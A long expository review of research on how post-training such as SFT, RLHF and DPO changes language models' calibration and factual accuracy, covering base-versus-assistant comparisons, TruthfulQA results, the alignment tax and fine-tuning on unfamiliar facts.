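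The calculation about guessing is trivial, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that benchmark scores shape training. This is clear for RLVR, because a reward given only for correct answers is a right-or-wrong grade. It is less obvious for RLHF, because a rater who recognises a false answer may well prefer an honest "I don't know", and a reward model can learn that preference. One could test the claim directly by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with the usual grading and one with penalties and stated targets. If both guessed equally often when unsure, grading would not be the main cause.

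## Calibration measured before and after post-training

A simple way to check these predictions is to ask a base model and the assistant built from it the same questions. Kadavath and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2022, as a side experiment in a study of base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their largest base models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, at least when the prompt listed the options by letter, but calibration became much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

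The RLHF versions looked badly miscalibrated on three sets of questions, but dividing the logits by 2.5 (a temperature of 2.5) largely corrected this on all three. This supports the idea that RLHF mostly sharpened the probabilities the base model already had. However, this was a quick test of one training recipe, and Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

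OpenAI published the best-known comparison in 2023, when it released GPT-4. Using part of MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects, it plotted the model's token confidence in each option against how often the option was right. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

Researchers still cite these two plots. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, cites OpenAI for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. But the plots compare calibration only before and after post-training as a whole, so they don't show whether instruction tuning caused any of the harm.

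### Semantic confidence in free-text answers

Those early comparisons used token confidence on questions with listed options. Nakkiran and colleagues tested free-text answers, in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four question sets:

- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.
- SimpleQA, factual questions that its creators selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models.
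- GSM8K, word problems from school mathematics.
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level mathematics.

Each prompt contained five example answers in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for mathematics only) written reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers measured semantic confidence from 50 replies to each question, and counted the model as right if its most common answer matched the reference answer. A separate language model extracted the short answer from each full sentence and, for the trivia and factual questions, judged which answers meant the same thing. The calibration measure was a smoothed version of ECE, which blends neighbouring confidence levels instead of grouping them into bins.

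Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This included models with under a billion parameters, which got many more questions wrong but also spread their samples over more answers. Accuracy and calibration error were not correlated across base models. Many of the assistants were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

Base models that wrote out their reasoning before answering became underconfident on both mathematics sets. On GSM8K, their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. Assistants that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the competition problems. So a model can lose its semantic calibration without any post-training, and post-training does not always make a model overconfident.

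The theory predicts this poor calibration with reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues ran their LoRA adapter test of the theory on five Qwen2.5 base models, using GSM8K. Calibration error was low where the adapter predicted the model's own answers well and high where it predicted them poorly, which happened for answers with reasoning and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers. These results are good evidence for the proposed mechanism, but they cover only 15 combinations of model and answer style, from one model family and one question set.

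The assistants' results are weaker evidence for the theory because it makes no prediction about calibration after RLHF or DPO. These results also mix the effects of training and prompt format, because only the assistants' prompts put the example questions in a chat template and added formatting instructions.

### Six pairs of open-weight models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of the template from that of training. They measured token confidence on MMLU in six models with released weights for both the base and assistant versions.

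| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant with template | ECE, base | ECE, assistant without template | ECE, assistant with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
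| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Most of the miscalibration remains when the post-trained model runs on plain text, so the template cannot be the main cause. Reliability diagrams published with Dual-Align, a method for repairing calibration, also show that post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B are overconfident.

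The models behind these averages vary widely. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.057 to 0.109, while Gemma 3 4B went from 0.062 to 0.421. An assistant that put virtually all its probability on one letter for every question and was right 58% of the time would have almost exactly the same figure as Gemma 3 4B, because its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 0.42. Its token probabilities would give almost no indication that an answer may be wrong.

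This reading assumes that the ECE counts only the letter the model chose. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a calculation over all four options, but their published figures look like scores for the chosen letter alone. If all four options counted, the imaginary assistant would have a Brier score of 0.21, but the reported score for Gemma 3 4B is 0.416. OpenAI's plots use all four letters, which can halve the ECE of a very confident model, so GPT-4's 0.074 is not directly comparable with any figure in the table.

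An overconfident model's ECE on its chosen answers can be at most about one minus its accuracy, so the models are easier to compare by how close they come to this ceiling. With the template, both Gemma assistants are at or very near the ceiling, the Qwen3 assistants reach 82% and 89% of it, and the two Llama assistants reach a little over half. The smaller model in each family has the higher ECE, but much of the difference reflects its lower accuracy. Relative to the ceiling, models from the same developer have similar ECEs regardless of size. This suggests that the developer's training recipe matters more than the number of parameters, although three developers are too few to be sure.

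These numbers are also somewhat noisy, because the test was probably small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the paper's results are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, or five per subject. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of several hundredths by chance. The base models may therefore be better calibrated than they look. The size of the rise for Llama 3.1 70B is also uncertain, but chance can't explain the Gemma or Qwen3 4B results.

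### Answers in the model's own turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that a model becomes more confident in an answer merely because the template marks it as the assistant's. They placed each of a question's four options either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. Then they asked the model how likely the option was to be correct, using P(True), a percentage or their scale of seven phrases.

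Confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by an average of 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for confidence expressed as percentages and 26.8 for confidence expressed in phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident in it.

This offers a cheap repair. After the model has answered, the software can copy the answer into a new user message and ask for a confidence there, with no retraining. The average ECE over the six models changed as follows:

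| Confidence measure | Base model | Assistant, answer in its own turn | Assistant, answer in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

With phrases, moving the answer brought the assistants' error below that of the base models. It removed about half of the increase in error with P(True) and most of it with percentages. The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3 30B's error with phrases fell from 0.567 to 0.131, whereas Llama 3.1 70B's error with percentages fell only from 0.414 to 0.394.

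The lower ECE for answers in the user's message may reflect lower confidence rather than better judgement. One option in four is right, so a model's confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. On average, they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answer was in the assistant's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's message. When confidence is this much too high, lowering it across the board reduces ECE even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One group of wrong answers suggests some improvement in discrimination, because it got a confidence near zero in the user's message and up to 60% in the assistant's turn. But the confidences for right and wrong answers generally overlapped heavily, and an AUROC for each framing would have shown whether discrimination improved overall.

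The objection is weaker for open-ended questions, where the model judges only one answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GSM8K, TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions), and MMLU without its answer options. Average ECE was again higher for the model's own answers, by 0.06 to 0.18, though the effect almost disappeared for Qwen3 30B on GSM8K. GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, also showed the effect. On the usual multiple-choice MMLU, it was 8 to 22 points more confident when the answers were its own.

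An assistant could easily show the ownership bias here and still be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to go along with what the user believes and gives way when the user insists. A sycophantic model should have more confidence in the user's answer, but this prompt introduces the answer neutrally, as a question "with answer", and the user never claims to believe it. The wording also changes slightly between the conditions, from "your answer" to "the answer", so position may not be the whole explanation.

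### Which stage does the damage?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say instruction tuning is the main cause of miscalibration, but they use the term for all the training between a base model and its released assistant. Finding which stage is responsible requires examining models saved between stages, and two papers that did this disagree.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models from LLaMA 7B. For instruction tuning they used either Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, or OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. They measured token confidence as the models predicted the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the answer letter on MMLU questions.

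Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more so with each pass through the data, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Training all the weights on Alpaca worsened calibration most. Training on OpenAssistant worsened it less, and on MMLU the first pass improved calibration before later passes undid the gain. With LoRA, ECE hardly rose from one pass to the next. Zhu and colleagues then trained the Alpaca-tuned model with PPO, using a reward model fitted to GPT-4's rankings of answers. Three passes of PPO did not significantly raise ECE further.

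Nakkiran and colleagues got a different result when they compared Mistral 7B, an instruction-tuned version of it, and that same version after further training with DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA 7B | Mistral 7B |
| Instruction tuning | Alpaca or OpenAssistant, three passes | The released Zephyr SFT model |
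| Preference training | PPO with LoRA | The released Zephyr DPO model |
| Confidence | Probability of a single token | Share of 50 sampled replies |
| Stage with the clear harm | Instruction tuning | DPO |

The two differ in almost every respect, so there are several possible explanations. Three passes through the small Alpaca dataset may have pushed the loss on new examples past its minimum, where the theory no longer implies that the model stays calibrated. Zhu and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of variety in the Alpaca answers, which form tight clusters when plotted by meaning, although they admit this is mostly intuition.

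The PPO run may also have changed the model too little to visibly harm calibration. It trained only a LoRA adapter, and LoRA had limited the damage in the instruction-tuning experiments. The starting model was also already miscalibrated, which left less room for calibration to worsen. DPO is a different algorithm, so PPO need not cause the same harm.

The two papers also measure confidence differently. Suppose instruction tuning teaches a model to open every reply with the same polite phrase. Its next-token probabilities on a Wikipedia article might get worse, while the share of its replies that give a particular answer, such as "Paris", stays the same. The damage would then appear in token confidence but not in semantic confidence. Neither paper tested this by applying both measures to both sets of models.

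Other comparisons are also mixed. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), which attributes overconfidence to reward models that favour confident answers, reports small changes in calibration in both directions between SFT and PPO. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, PPO lowered its ECE from 0.208 to 0.173 on a set of common-sense questions but raised it from 0.861 to 0.884 on GSM8K.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) further supports Nakkiran and colleagues. Its experiment started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant whose original training ended with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. It then compared three ways of continuing that training on identical data: SFT, more GRPO, and DPO. SFT restored good calibration. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but left the AUROC about the same.

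This shows that SFT can repair calibration, but not that it usually does. The training data included exercises in which the model evaluates answers, and for GSM8K and TriviaQA the target answers were the model's own correct ones. This is very different from training a model to imitate another model's answers to Alpaca's instructions. Whether instruction tuning harms calibration probably depends on the data and the number of passes over it.

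### Confidence in words and percentages

Because post-training may make an assistant's token probabilities less reliable, an alternative is to ask the assistant how sure it is. Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested assistants, stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.608, far worse than the 0.220 for the same assistants' token confidence.

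Different protocols could explain much of this. Tian and colleagues asked the model for its confidence in its best guess, as a chatbot user would. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each question's four options one at a time, including the three wrong ones.

The same model can have very different ECEs depending on which answers researchers ask it to rate. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and picks the right option 70% of the time. If researchers ask only about its picks, its ECE is 0.10, which looks respectable. If they ask about every option, its ECE is 0.55, because only 25% of the options are right.

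The token probabilities of the four answer letters can't add up to more than 1, but confidences obtained by asking about each option separately can. For the measure whose confidences added up to 315%, the average was 79% per option. Only one option in four is correct, so the ECE had to be at least 0.54.

Which protocol is better depends on the use. A patient who asks a single question mainly needs the confidence in that one answer to be right. A doctor who asks about each of four possible diagnoses needs the model to give low confidence to the wrong ones, and the 2026 results are a serious warning for that use. The model that always gives 80% confidence has a low ECE on its own picks, but it would help neither the patient nor the doctor tell a right answer from a wrong one.

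Post-training only partly explains the poor results with words and percentages. The base models already had an average ECE of 0.393 with percentages and 0.340 with phrases, even though their token confidence was well calibrated, and post-training made the calibration of stated confidence worse. The two papers may both be right about the models and protocols they tested, but only a study that runs both protocols on the same assistants could confirm this.

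### What pairs of released models cannot show

Comparing a released base model with its assistant version shows only the combined effect of everything the developer did in between. The Gemma 3 assistants are far more overconfident than the Llama 3.1 ones, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the demonstrations, the reward or the length of training is the cause. Checkpoints from after each stage, like those of the Tülu 3 models, would help to identify it.

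Counting the pairs also exaggerates the amount of evidence. If models from one family share a recipe, the six pairs of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues amount to three tests of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues have 650 evaluations mainly because they tested each model with several question sets and answer styles, so that count exaggerates the evidence too. Their evaluations are good evidence that miscalibration is common among assistants, but they don't show how often a new recipe would cause it.

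Post-training changes accuracy as well as confidence. Gemma 3 4B gained 8.7 percentage points on MMLU, so some of its answers changed from wrong to right, and higher confidence in those answers was justified. An average over all questions mixes this justified increase with unjustified confidence in answers that stayed wrong. Comparing the base model and the assistant question by question would separate the two.

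ECE can rise because the assistant has lost information about which answers are right or merely because its probabilities are too sharp, as seems to have happened in Kadavath and colleagues' study. With little compute, researchers could test which explanation fits the six open-weight pairs by fitting a temperature for each assistant on some MMLU subjects, then measuring its ECE and AUROC on the others.

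## Factual accuracy measured before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open-weight assistants, which answered more MMLU questions correctly than their base models did but were less well calibrated. However, MMLU mainly tests one kind of factual accuracy, and post-training can improve one kind while harming another.

Recall is the ability to produce a fact that appeared in the pretraining text, such as the capital of Australia. Resistance to misconceptions is the ability to give the correct answer when that text contains both the truth and a popular falsehood. A base model asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack may repeat the myth because it is common on the web, even if the model could also have produced the correct answer. Faithfulness is the ability to keep to a source in the prompt, for example when summarising a patient's notes. A model that knows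 a lot about medicine can still be unfaithful if it adds facts that the notes don't contain.

Post-training probably affects these abilities differently. OpenAI's 13,000 demonstrations could hardly have taught GPT-3 many new facts, but could more easily have taught it to answer in the style of a careful expert instead of an average web page.

### InstructGPT and common misconceptions

TruthfulQA contains 817 short questions, many of them about popular myths. Ouyang and colleagues preceded each question with six example questions and answers. Automatic graders judged whether each reply was true and whether it was also informative, because "I have no comment" is never false but gives no information. In a second version, the researchers also instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The table shows the results for the models with 175 billion parameters.

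| Model | True, examples only | True and informative, examples only | True, with instruction | True and informative, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| RLHF without pretraining text | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT (RLHF with pretraining text) | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

With only examples in the prompt, the SFT model gave far more true replies than GPT-3, but nearly all the extra ones were uninformative, whereas InstructGPT's were nearly all informative. InstructGPT's share of replies that were both true and informative was 44 percentage points higher than GPT-3's with examples only, but 7 points higher with the added instruction. InstructGPT's share of true replies fell by 10 points with that instruction, even though it should have made the model more cautious.

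The gain also grew with model size. With examples only, it was 9 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 28 at 6 billion and 44 at 175 billion. Human ratings improved less. Ouyang and colleagues describe these improvements as small but significant, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

TruthfulQA selected some questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which puts the baseline at a disadvantage. The effect seems small, because leaving those questions out reduced the improvement by only a couple of points.

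TruthfulQA also does not test for some kinds of falsehood. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories, although it added that no scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. InstructGPT also hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. They suspect it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters.

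### Answers based on a supplied text

Labellers also marked whether replies to customers' prompts contained information that was not in the supplied text. Ouyang and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT. OpenAI's January 2022 post announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, also includes the SFT model and gives rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The two InstructGPT figures may cover different model sizes, but the SFT model's rate is less than half of either.

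Some of the gap between 8% and 17% may have existed before reinforcement learning began, so RLHF did not necessarily undo part of the benefit of instruction tuning. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a different model than the SFT model in this comparison. The SFT model had made 16 passes through the demonstrations, whereas the starting model had made two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in.

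Reply length could also matter, because labellers gave each reply a single yes-or-no mark. If every sentence had a 4% chance of containing something not in the source, 7.8% of two-sentence replies would contain a hallucination, compared with 18.5% of five-sentence replies. If RLHF made replies longer, the added length could therefore explain the whole gap without any change in the rate per sentence. Counting the unsupported statements in each reply would show whether it does.

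GPT-3's 41% hallucination rate probably overstates the benefit of post-training. A base model that ignores an instruction to summarise and continues the text instead will add new information, so part of that rate reflects a failure to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The evidence also covers only a small share of use, since summarisation, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up about 9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data.

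Even so, these figures are a reason for caution when choosing a model to summarise medical records. Labellers preferred the RLHF models' replies to the SFT model's overall, but the SFT model had the lowest hallucination rate.

### The alignment tax

RLHF also lowered scores on several standard benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of performance that comes with making a model follow people's wishes. They tested each model both zero-shot (with no worked examples in the prompt) and few-shot (with some). These are the results at 175 billion parameters:

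| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

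SQuADv2 contains questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP requires simple reasoning about a passage, such as working out which age group was the second largest. HellaSwag tests common sense, and the French row tests translation. Since SQuADv2 and DROP both depend on a supplied text, a model that hallucinates less on customers' documents can still get worse at answering questions about a passage.

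Part of this loss may reflect style. SQuADv2 and DROP use the F1 score, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer and penalises extra words. A correct reply that contains all three words of a reference answer plus nine others scores only 0.4. Worked examples show the model how short its answers should be, and they reduced InstructGPT's deficit on DROP from 12 points to 2, which suggests that most of the zero-shot loss there came from the form of the answers. Style can't easily explain the loss in the model fine-tuned without pretraining text, which was still 18 points behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2 with worked examples.

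OpenAI tried to reverse these declines by adding a pretraining term to InstructGPT's objective. This eliminated the few-shot decline on SQuADv2 and recovered 10 of the 13 points lost on translation, but it barely helped on zero-shot DROP. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising the KL penalty in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but even 100 times the default penalty did not reverse the declines. This may be because the penalty compares the model with its starting version only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it does little to preserve behaviour on other kinds of text.

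At least in this experiment, adding pretraining text to restore benchmark performance partly undid the gain in resistance to misconceptions. The share of true and informative TruthfulQA replies fell from 75.2% to 68.9% in the largest model and from 52.4% to 28.5% in the smallest (prompted with examples only), probably because pretraining text contains the myths that TruthfulQA tests.

### GPT-4 and newer models

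OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a similar contrast between recall and resistance to misconceptions. The base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from a set of professional and academic exams. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam performance came mainly from pretraining. Scores could still have risen on some exams and fallen on others.

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and most of the improvement came after RLHF. After this training, the model correctly rejected the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. However, OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain might be memorisation. OpenAI also reports that GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 on its internal factuality tests, but these are two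 different generations of model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

The MMLU gains of the six newer open-weight assistants do not necessarily mean that they contain more facts than their base models. Post-training may have made them better at answering multiple-choice questions, or its data may have included exam questions similar to MMLU's.

A better test of recall would be to have each base model and the assistant trained from it answer in free text, and to count wrong answers and refusals separately.

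### A fall in truthfulness after general preference training

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) found in a controlled experiment that standard post-training made models worse on TruthfulQA. They trained the base versions of Llama 7B and three models from the open-weight Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 examples from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Each example is a conversation with a preferred and a rejected reply, both generated by a language model.

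Li and colleagues first applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to each model using the preferred replies, then ran PPO and DPO separately from the resulting model. They tested the models from each stage on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with four or five options per question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the four models and both methods, mostly during SFT. The 25% appears to be a relative change, like a drop from 40% accuracy to 30%.

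This is the opposite of what happened with InstructGPT and GPT-4, and the training data is a plausible reason. OpenAI's labellers wrote their own demonstrations, whereas the models of Li and colleagues learned to imitate another model's replies, including any errors in them. The people who compared those replies judged general helpfulness and harmlessness, so they could prefer a reply that was false.

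The format of the test could also be responsible. Random guessing would get 20–25% of the questions right, so small models' scores may have little room to drop before they reach chance. Training on open-ended conversation could also make a model worse at choosing from a list of answers without making its statements less true. Asking the same questions in free text would help to distinguish the two explanations.

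In the same experiment, Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements about groups of people. The rate of agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%, again mostly because of SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users. If so, the models might also accept a user's mistaken belief about a drug.

#### Tracing the change to training examples

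Li and colleagues tried to find out which training examples were responsible. Their method estimates how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the model's loss on a set of test outputs. If the extra weight would make the trained model's outputs more likely relative to the earlier model's, the example probably contributed to the change. Averaging over examples gives each training stage a contribution score between −1 and 1.

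The scores were small. For the two largest models, they lay between about −0.02 and 0.12 across all five properties studied, which included truthfulness, toxicity and privacy. Li and colleagues note that a low average usually means a few examples account for most of the change. They also selected examples that looked harmful to a human reader, and the scores for these mostly matched their expectations.

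This is suggestive, but the method relies on several approximations. It was designed for models with small LoRA adapters, so Li and colleagues had to convert their fully fine-tuned models into that form. For PPO, they traced the influence of examples on the reward model, not the language model. A direct check is to remove the examples with the most harmful scores, retrain, and see whether truthfulness recovers.

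#### Do the results apply to current assistants?

Li and colleagues expect larger models to show similar trends, because earlier research found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. This argument is weak for truthfulness, since InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA grew with model size. Current assistants also differ from the models in the study in more than size. Tülu 3, for example, had a separate RLVR stage that rewarded correct answers, whereas Li and colleagues trained their models on one general dataset.

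I therefore expect these results to be weak evidence about the best commercial assistants, but they may apply to a hospital or small company that fine-tunes a small open-weight model on public preference data.

### What changes inside the model

If post-training mostly doesn't change recall but does change how a model answers misleading questions, the model may keep the same facts and learn to use them differently. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for evidence of this inside Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with the developer's assistant version and with a version trained only with SFT.

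To find where a model stores a fact, they used a technique called causal tracing. At every layer of the network, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer uses as input. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record all the hidden states.
2. Do the same with a false statement that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
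3. Run the false statement again, but replace one hidden state with the one from the same position in the true statement.

If the replacement moves the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that position carries information about the fact. Repeating the third step for every layer and token maps where the information is.

The maps of the base and post-trained models were almost identical. For the Llama models, the correlations were between 0.98 and 1.00 on seven sets of statements about subjects such as cities, number comparisons and Spanish translations. One set came from the SFT model's training data, so the result also covers facts used in post-training.

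These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because Du and colleagues rescaled each map to its own range and set everything in the lower half to zero. A map would look the same even if post-training had halved every effect. The maps are good evidence that the locations do not change, but not that the facts remain equally easy to retrieve.

Du and colleagues also moved hidden states between models. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse transfer often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

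#### A direction for truth

Earlier researchers had found that models represent true and false statements in consistently different ways. Subtracting the average hidden state of false statements from that of true ones gives a "truthfulness direction". Du and colleagues found that this direction was very similar before and after post-training, but that the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed considerably. They could also use a base model's truthfulness direction to alter the post-trained model's judgements of truth.

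This fits the idea that a base model can already distinguish many true statements from false ones, and that post-training mainly affects how it uses that information. But the statements were short and simple, and the models only had to judge them. Hallucinations are most likely with rare facts, and a model may have no useful internal signal for those. A separate test would need to check whether the same direction distinguishes a real side effect from an invented one when the model writes its own answer.

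#### Entropy neurons and confidence

Du and colleagues also looked for the cause of the change in confidence. They focused on entropy neurons, which have little direct effect on which token the model ranks highest but can scale down all the logits together, much like raising the temperature. These neurons were a plausible cause because, if post-training weakened them, the model would become more confident without changing its answers.

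The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, and Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. Overlap alone does not fully establish this, because the same neurons could have a weaker effect after training. A more direct test would be to switch them off in both models and compare how much confidence rises.

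## Fine-tuning experiments on what the demonstrations teach

To find out which feature of the training examples changes a model, researchers train copies of one base model on example answers that differ in a single respect. They have most closely studied whether the base model had already learned the facts in those answers, because Schulman argued that training on unfamiliar facts would teach it to guess.

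### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They used short factual questions about 12 kinds of relation, such as birthplaces, capitals and record labels. To find out what the model knew, they put each question to it in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they recorded one "greedy" answer, which always takes the most likely next token, and 16 randomly sampled ones. The 170 answers determined the category of the question:

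| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right in all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right in some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, but at least one sampled answer right | 17% |
| Unknown | No right answer among the 170 | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues used training sets of 6,142 questions each, with their true answers. The sets differed in their share of Unknown questions but had the same mix of relations. The researchers updated all the model's weights over 50 passes through the training set, by the end of which the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions shared no people, places or answers with the training set, so the model had to rely on facts from pretraining. A lower test score therefore meant it had become worse at using facts it already had.

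The model learned Unknown examples much more slowly than Known ones (the other three categories together). Its accuracy on a separate development set peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then declined as the model learned the rest. When half the training examples were Unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% after 50 passes.

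A linear formula fitted these results well, with an $R^2$ of 0.86:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the set is Unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points, which is close to the drop above.

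The formula alone can't rule out that long training lowers accuracy whatever the examples contain. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples and trained again on the rest. When training stopped at peak accuracy, the models did almost equally well with or without the Unknown examples. After 50 passes through the data, the models trained only on Known examples had lost very little accuracy, while the others had lost much more. Either stopping early or removing the Unknown examples therefore avoided most of the loss.

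Training on one category at a time showed how severe the harm can be:

| Training examples | All test questions, at peak | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, at peak | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

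After 50 training passes on Unknown facts, the model wrongly answered 44% of the questions that it had originally answered correctly with every prompt. MaybeKnown examples were the best for training. They raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown examples. A developer who fine-tuned a model only on facts it already reliably produces would therefore lose some of the benefit of fine-tuning.

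### A habit of guessing, or interference?

Performance also fell on seven relations absent from the training data, by at most about 6 points, compared with 14 for the trained relations. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without a basis, as Schulman suggested. But they counted any wrong answer to a previously known question as a hallucination, and a model that had forgotten the fact would make the same error.

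*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) favours the second explanation. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, it made errors about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece had no such effect, even when the model learned many facts of this kind. If the errors came from a general habit of guessing, they should have appeared in both cases. The result suggests that new facts overwrite older ones about similar-looking names. Alternatively, the model may have learned to guess about codes, but the habit did not carry over to ordinary names.

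Earlier work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also points to interference. After a model learned new facts, the answers it had learned became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

If the problem is interference, developers need to protect the old facts. The 2026 paper does this with self-distillation, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities. It reports that the model could then learn the task and the new facts while keeping the old ones. Freezing some of the weights also preserved the old facts, but the model then failed to learn the new ones.

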